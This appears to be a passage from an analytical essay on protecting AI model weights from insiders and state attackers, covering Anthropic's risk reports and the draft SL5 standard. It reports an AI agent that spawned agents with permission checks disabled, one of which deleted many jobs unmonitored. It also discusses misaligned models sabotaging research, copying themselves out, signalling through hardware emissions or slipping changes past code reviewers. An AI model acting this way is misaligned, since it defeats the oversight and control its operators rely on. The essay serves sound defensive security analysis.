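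The critics thought most readers would take "insiders" to mean people who work for Anthropic. The policy's list of covered attackers does refer to "internal employees", and its requirements for partners are in a separate section. One critic estimated that Anthropic's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while most readers would expect it to exclude 50 to 100.

The footnote refers to access to *systems that process* weights, a much broader category than authorised access to the weights themselves. A technician may be able to open a server without having permission to read anything on it. The employee had understood the exclusion to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and doubted that the partners had thousands of them. The employee didn't know why the policy had used the broader wording.

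On the employee's narrower reading, most data-centre technicians aren't sophisticated insiders, so the policy should protect the weights from them. That leaves a technical dispute over whether they could steal the weights. Defenders of the cloud providers cited AWS's Nitro, which gives AWS staff no way to log in to a host. Critics replied that attackers with unlimited physical access have often defeated such protections.

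The critics' reading of "insiders" seems closer to the policy's text. Anthropic can fairly argue that it never intended to promise protection against Amazon's or Google's executives, but it could have written that in the policy. The employee offered to push for clearer wording in the next version. The July 2026 version doesn't define "insiders", so the question remains open.

### The 2026 policy

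Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company had originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, because less careful developers might then set the pace.

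Anthropic addresses malicious administrators mainly in the recommendations. It believes that once AI can automate most AI research, developers should be able to show that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" couldn't use that access to cause a catastrophe. The recommendation covers everyone up to the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff. Meeting it would probably require strong controls or monitoring, and strict separation between parts of the company.

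Anthropic's own plan for that stage relies more on detection. The company intends to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems. It also plans ambitious research into defences against the best-resourced attackers.

For its current models, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, although the specific measures may change. It could therefore replace two-party control with another measure it considers equally good.

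### What the risk reports reveal

The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months and to describe in it any noteworthy departures from the protections it described before. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's analysis of the second report, lists ten controls on model weights, including two-party approval and bandwidth limits.

Another control makes people with privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour. A thief who copies a one-hour session at a random moment has about a 56% chance of getting the 27 minutes needed to take the full weights at 10 gigabits a second. At 100 megabits a second, the session would always end long before the transfer finished. Frequent logins therefore also work much better with a low bandwidth limit.

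Anthropic redacted its caveats to six of the ten controls and didn't reveal which six had them. If it had chosen the six at random, there would be an 87% chance that two-party approval, the bandwidth limits or both had a caveat. The choice wasn't random, so this only shows how little outsiders can conclude from the list. In 2025 Anthropic had said it was working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, but not how many there were. Like OpenAI, it could probably publish a total without helping a thief much.

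The August report still excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws. According to the blogger, Anthropic says no leading AI developer can currently stop such attackers. Anthropic also expects theft to become harder to prevent, partly because it keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies. As it closes other ways to use its models without safeguards, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

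The report also describes a failure of internal monitoring. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions made the agent start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic discovered the problem from the missing jobs rather than from a monitoring alert.

Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because neither the employee's AI use nor the agents' activity was in its monitoring records. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. Its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all activity on sensitive clusters, so a malicious administrator may be able to act unmonitored.

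Anthropic said in 2025 that outside auditors had suggested important improvements to its early ASL-3 security designs, and that it had also hired specialists to attempt break-ins. METR (2026) reviewed the February risk report's section on automated research, which is a separate subject from weight security. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a board of trustees for Anthropic's public mission, can request an outside review of any risk report but did not do so for the August one, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

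Anthropic also plans to commission a roughly annual third-party review of its compliance with the policy. The review will cover whether the company followed its main procedures, such as publishing risk reports, rather than how well its protections worked. To test two-party control, an auditor could submit improper requests, as at OpenAI. The auditor would also need to try to reach the weights without a request and attempt a large transfer during an approved session.

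### Two weeks of access to Mythos Preview

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic gained unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model was far more capable than Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The contractors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, which let them send requests to Mythos Preview and other models. They could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day.

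The contractors didn't access any model weights or customer data. Their key let them send prompts to the model and read its outputs while the weights stayed on the servers, so the incident didn't involve two-party control over the weights.

A thief can still learn a lot from a model by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and the resulting model improves on tests of high-risk abilities. Collecting 10,000 transcripts in two weeks would mean gathering about one every two minutes, which a simple program could easily do. The blogger's account doesn't mention any sign that the contractors tried this.

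Anthropic responded quickly once it knew about the problem, but took much longer to discover it. If a theft of weights went unnoticed for two weeks, even a limit of 100 megabits a second would let the thief take seven full copies. Companies may detect a large transfer sooner than the misuse of an API key, but they should test this before choosing a limit.

As with the key stolen from BeyondTrust, limiting what the contractors' key could do would probably have helped more than shortening its life.

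## The draft SL5 standard and insiders working for a state

Anthropic's policy excludes its own administrators and any state programme that specifically targets the company from the threats it covers. A non-profit task force published the draft SL5 standard in March 2026 for companies that want to stop both, including an administrator recruited by a foreign intelligence service.

SL5 is the highest level on RAND's scale. Two unnamed people put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, according to a Financial Times story retold by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. AI companies have started hiring from US intelligence agencies to counter state espionage, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

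### An attacker with a billion dollars

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, assume a state operation comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. The operation runs for years on a budget of up to $1 billion and can use infrastructure and access that the state has built up over decades. Its main target in the draft is a company close to fully automating its AI research.

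About 100 technical specialists, including security engineers from leading AI companies, worked with the task force. The draft's acknowledgments name OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, but this doesn't mean they endorse the whole draft.

The draft is a set of additions to SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls published by the US standards institute NIST. For each control it covers, the draft reprints NIST's text and adds guidance for SL5. It isn't a NIST document, and NIST has a separate project to adapt the catalogue to AI systems.

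This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It has no detailed rules on session recordings, short-lived certificates or just-in-time grants, and its authentication section covers accelerators, not administrator logins. For now, a company could follow the draft's specific guidance closely and still use static SSH keys. The task force plans to add most controls from existing government standards later.

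The task force updated the text on 4 June 2026 but kept the version number at 0.1 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, *About*, 2026).

### Weight enclaves and signed code

Under the draft, a company develops, trains and internally runs its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, weight enclaves isolate the machines that work directly with the weights. Each enclave occupies a single site, and hardware caps the rate at which data can leave it.

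Only approved programs can run in an enclave, and the company must test and sign all code before deploying it there. The draft also bans interactive coding environments. It doesn't specify whether this includes an administrator's command line, but the list of approved programs would limit what anyone could do with one.

An outsider who controls an administrator's laptop can't reach this network from the internet, so the methods that worked against Uber and Binance would fail. They would have to smuggle in malicious code with incoming data or hardware, or recruit someone who works inside. Enclaves therefore make a company's staff and suppliers more attractive targets.

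The draft's main obstacle to a malicious administrator is dual authorization, another name for multi-party approval. A company can enforce it with approval software or by splitting a cryptographic key. Each company chooses which commands need it, with emphasis on operations involving the protected models and the keys that secure them.

That choice matters a lot because, as at Google, an administrator who could deploy code alone wouldn't need to request the weights. The company should therefore require two people to sign code, change the list of approved programs, or change the cap on outgoing data.

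### Keeping the weights from root on the host

Each accelerator sits in a host, an ordinary server whose processor sends it work. Root on the host normally gives an administrator a way to the weights. The draft would close it by making the accelerator a separate security domain, whose rules the host can't override:

1. When the accelerator starts, it loads only firmware that its manufacturer has signed. It rejects anything else, even from someone with full control of the host.
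2. It proves its identity and settings through attestation, using a key built into the chip.
3. The weights arrive through the host in encrypted form.
4. The accelerator cuts off the host's access to part of its memory, then decrypts the weights there.
5. It runs only signed code, and encrypts anything it sends to other accelerators.
6. It encrypts the results before it lets the host read that memory again.

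An administrator with root on the host could still stop the job or restart the machine, but would see only encrypted weights. This would protect equally well against a compromised administrator and a malicious one, because it doesn't depend on who is logged in.

The host still decides which approved operations to run and in what order. An administrator might combine several harmless operations into a harmful sequence, which the draft calls a composition attack. For example, normal work could require one operation that copies a block of memory and another that returns a block as a result, but together they could return the weights.

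Thiergart and colleagues suggest two defences. The accelerator's firmware could check that operations run in an approved sequence, as in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC. Alternatively, engineers could merge many small operations into a few large programs and verify that no combination of them leaks data. The second approach doesn't need the chip maker's help but gives the company more work. The task force doesn't yet know whether either approach would be practical for training or research into how models work internally.

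### What current chips lack

The draft names NVIDIA's Blackwell as an example of a chip that falls short. Blackwell can isolate its memory and verify code, but both features depend on a protected area of the host's processor instead of the accelerator. Commercial chipmakers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to protect against, and existing products have no defence against composition attacks. The SL5 Task Force's updated *Security Architecture Overview* lists the same gaps.

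Relying on the host's processor is a serious weakness, because physical attacks like TEE.fail can extract that processor's attestation keys. Blackwell also leaves the weights in plaintext in the host's memory by default, as Asad and Grunseid noted, so a company has to turn on even these incomplete protections.

A company can't add the missing features to chips it has already bought. Chip designers have to include them before manufacturing begins, so the draft tells companies to negotiate with manufacturers years in advance. This scheme also gives the manufacturer more power, because its signing key controls the firmware that enforces every other rule. A state that couldn't recruit anyone at the AI company might try the manufacturer instead.

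### Five levels of vetting and two people in the room

The draft assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights.

| Level | What the draft asks of the employee |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A standard confidentiality agreement, periodic criminal checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | Also reporting foreign contacts and accepting limits on second jobs |
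| SenL-4 | Also giving notice of travel, and interviews with the employee and their references |
| SenL-5 | Also intensive monitoring, special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving the company |

The company rescreens people every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. If a state recruits a custodian at a random moment between screenings, the next screening is on average six and a half months away. That is long enough to plan a theft, so the company has to rely mainly on monitoring between screenings.

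All the hardware on the SL5 network, and every place where staff can use it, must be inside "Red Zones", which are shielded rooms built to the standards for US intelligence facilities, with interlocking doors and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. People with SenL-5 clearance may enter without an escort, but two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and visiting technicians, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout.

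This makes it hard for one person to attach a device to a server unseen. But as the NSA's unlocked racks showed, a second person in the room is little use if they are busy with a different machine.

The rule may also cover too many people. Ordinary researchers would use the SL5 network, so they would work in Red Zones. If 300 of them lacked SenL-5 clearance and one escort could watch five people, the company would need 60 escorts at a time. It could clear the researchers as custodians instead, but then far more people would hold the highest clearance than the 20 whom RAND would allow to copy weights. The June version of the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* refers to unescorted access to weight enclaves, which fewer people would have, but the architecture overview still applies SenL-5 to every Red Zone.

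The company's own security chief or site security manager certifies its buildings. The task force isn't sure this gives meaningful assurance, and the NSA's overly favourable reports on its own reforms suggest it might not.

### The odds of finding a corrupt approver

Suppose a malicious administrator wants to export a protected model and needs approval from one of 50 colleagues. Each colleague has a 1% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. If the administrator can identify and choose a corrupt colleague, the request succeeds whenever at least one of the 50 is corrupt, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If the system assigns the approver at random, the request has a 1% chance of succeeding.

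| How the company selects approvers | Chance that the malicious request succeeds |
|---|---|
| Requester chooses one of 50 | 39% |
| Requester chooses one of 10 | 9.6% |
| Requester chooses two of 50 | 8.9% |
| System assigns one at random | 1% |
| System assigns two at random | 0.01% |

Assigning approvers at random helps much more than better vetting would. When the requester chooses the approver, vetting that removed half the corrupt colleagues would lower the chance of success from 39% to 22%. Random assignment cuts the 39% by a factor of almost 40 and takes little effort.

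NIST's text suggests rotating approval duties to reduce collusion, but unlike random assignment, rotation lets an administrator who can see next month's rota wait for an accomplice's shift. That brings the chance of reaching a corrupt approver back to 39%. An administrator who can repeat a request to 20 different approvers has about an 18% chance of reaching a corrupt one, if the refusals don't raise an alarm.

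Dual authorization is still worth having when requesters choose their approvers. In a group of 51 people, each with the same 1% risk, there is a 40% chance that at least one is corrupt, but only a 9% chance that at least two are.

The draft also requires a SenL-5 custodian to take part in every dual authorization for weight operations. If the company has five custodians, a requester who can choose among them has a 4.9% chance of finding a corrupt one. A small group is safer in this model, although a state would find it easier to study and pressure five people than 50.

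### Deceiving or coercing an honest approver

In the model, honest colleagues always refuse a malicious request, but in practice they may not recognise one. Suppose an honest approver grants a well-disguised request 10% of the time. With random assignment, the chance of success rises from 1% to 10.9% (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10). Removing every corrupt colleague would then lower it only to 10%.

If the company assigned two approvers who judged the request independently, the chance would fall to about 1.2%. But if both read the same convincing repair ticket, both might believe it, and the chance would stay close to 10%. The approvers should therefore check different things. One could confirm the fault with the monitoring system while the other calls the data centre supposed to receive the weights.

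A state can also raise the 1% by offering bribes. Offering $10 million to each of the 50 approvers would cost $500 million, half the budget the draft assumes. But approaching that many people would be risky for the state. If each had a 50% chance of reporting the offer, approaching just five would produce at least one report 97% of the time. Companies need to make reporting easy and safe, including for people who hesitated at first.

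Employees may be less likely to report threats than bribes, particularly if the state can reach their families. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes clear procedures for contacting the government about threats, and possibly special protection for people who could undermine a system's security alone. Assigning approvers at random helps against threats too, because a state that doesn't know who will approve a request has to coerce many people in advance.

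Experts who took part in a RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for attackers at every level, from amateurs to leading states. The study was about the theft of training methods, which an employee can give away in conversation. Weights are harder to pass on that way, but a recruited administrator is dangerous in either case.

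### The cost to research speed

The most common objection is that a company working under these rules would fall behind its competitors. Thiergart made part of this case in 2025, saying that the strict separation of information used in secret US programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Also, few leading engineers would agree to move to the desert to work beside a data centre.

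The draft makes some allowance for this. The SL5 network can include offices in cities such as San Francisco, and researchers can run experimental code outside the enclaves without full human review. AI models can also run experiments there in confined environments.

Work that needs the weights would still slow down. Suppose engineers tracing a numerical error have to run 12 programs on the weights, writing each one after seeing the last result. If testing and signing each program took four hours, the checks alone would add 48 hours. Training across several sites may become impossible, because the draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves and requires staff to carry large amounts of data on encrypted drives.

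Nevo answers that the country should develop the tools now and decide later whether to use them, so that research doesn't slow down in the meantime. This is a good argument for preparing, but it only postpones the slowdown. A company would probably face the decision when its models were most valuable and its competitors were closest behind, which is when a slowdown would be hardest to accept. Nevo also argues that companies underinvest in security because acting alone puts them at a disadvantage. A requirement for all the leading companies would reduce that problem, at least within one country.

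### Vetting without government powers

A private employer can't search intelligence files or question people with a government investigator's authority. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting may not be enough against the attacker they assume. Their March text proposed a "Private SF-86", a questionnaire modelled on the US government's security clearance form. The June text no longer mentions it. Instead, a company could enter a formal partnership that uses government investigators, or use the sensitivity levels without them. The SL5 Task Force considers the partnership stronger, but it may require new laws.

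State law limits what companies can do alone. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) explains that, in California, an employer who commissions certain background reports must tell the candidate what the inquiry covers, get written permission and offer a copy. A counter-espionage specialist told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because the company can't show a suspected spy its assessment. Nevo points to US nuclear regulation as a precedent for exceptions to employment law.

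A national security memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, these may include help with vetting staff. The government could then withhold its sensitive evidence and give the company only a recommendation about an employee, as Just Security suggests, but the employee might find it very hard to challenge a mistaken recommendation.

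Ordinary US clearances are also a poor fit for AI companies' staff. Thiergart considers them too slow, and many important researchers aren't US citizens. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. It recommends judging people by contacts and conduct instead of nationality, and reserving the deepest checks for the few who can move raw weights or disable safeguards. This seems right for both security and fairness. Snowden and Sharp were both Americans, and a company that excluded most foreign researchers would lose many honest colleagues who could notice something wrong.

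### Whether SL5 can be ready by 2028 or 2029

The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. It is building mock SL5 data centres with leading AI companies, according to MATS, a research training programme where Thiergart is a mentor.

Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of the most advanced models and defend them against a state's top-priority operations. Nevo's plan starts with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. Full-sized facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and belong to the government.

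The chips look like the hardest part to finish on time. The draft lists the availability of suitable accelerators as an open question, and a manufacturer that hasn't started designing the features may need years. Companies could have the buildings, vetting and approval rules ready by 2028 but still run models on chips that trust the host.

Even 2028 could be too late for the draft's main purpose. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated AI researchers by that year. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, by default, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

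A company can already assign approvers at random, require two people to sign code that handles weights, and keep interactive tools off the machines that store the weights. These steps wouldn't achieve SL5, but they would make it much harder for a recruited administrator to steal the weights.

### AI models as insiders

The draft counts AI models among the possible insiders, since a misaligned model might sabotage research or try to copy itself out. The draft has no measures specific to this threat yet. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against states to cover much of it, and a later version will probably address it directly.

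Some defenses, such as a cap on outgoing data, work whether a person or a model is sending the weights. The draft also requires shielded racks in the enclaves, partly because an advanced model might signal to the outside by varying the electromagnetic emissions of its hardware. The shielding must reduce these signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power.

The staff controls carry over much less well to models. A model has no foreign travel to report or references to interview. Copies of one model share the same flaws, so randomly assigning them to approve each other's requests would give no protection.

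Models would also write much of the code that people sign for use in the enclaves, and run experiments elsewhere on the network with less review. A model could try to weaken the controls by hiding a change in code that a tired reviewer would approve. Thiergart said in 2025 that no design could contain a superintelligent system indefinitely, but that strong containment could give people time to find better solutions.
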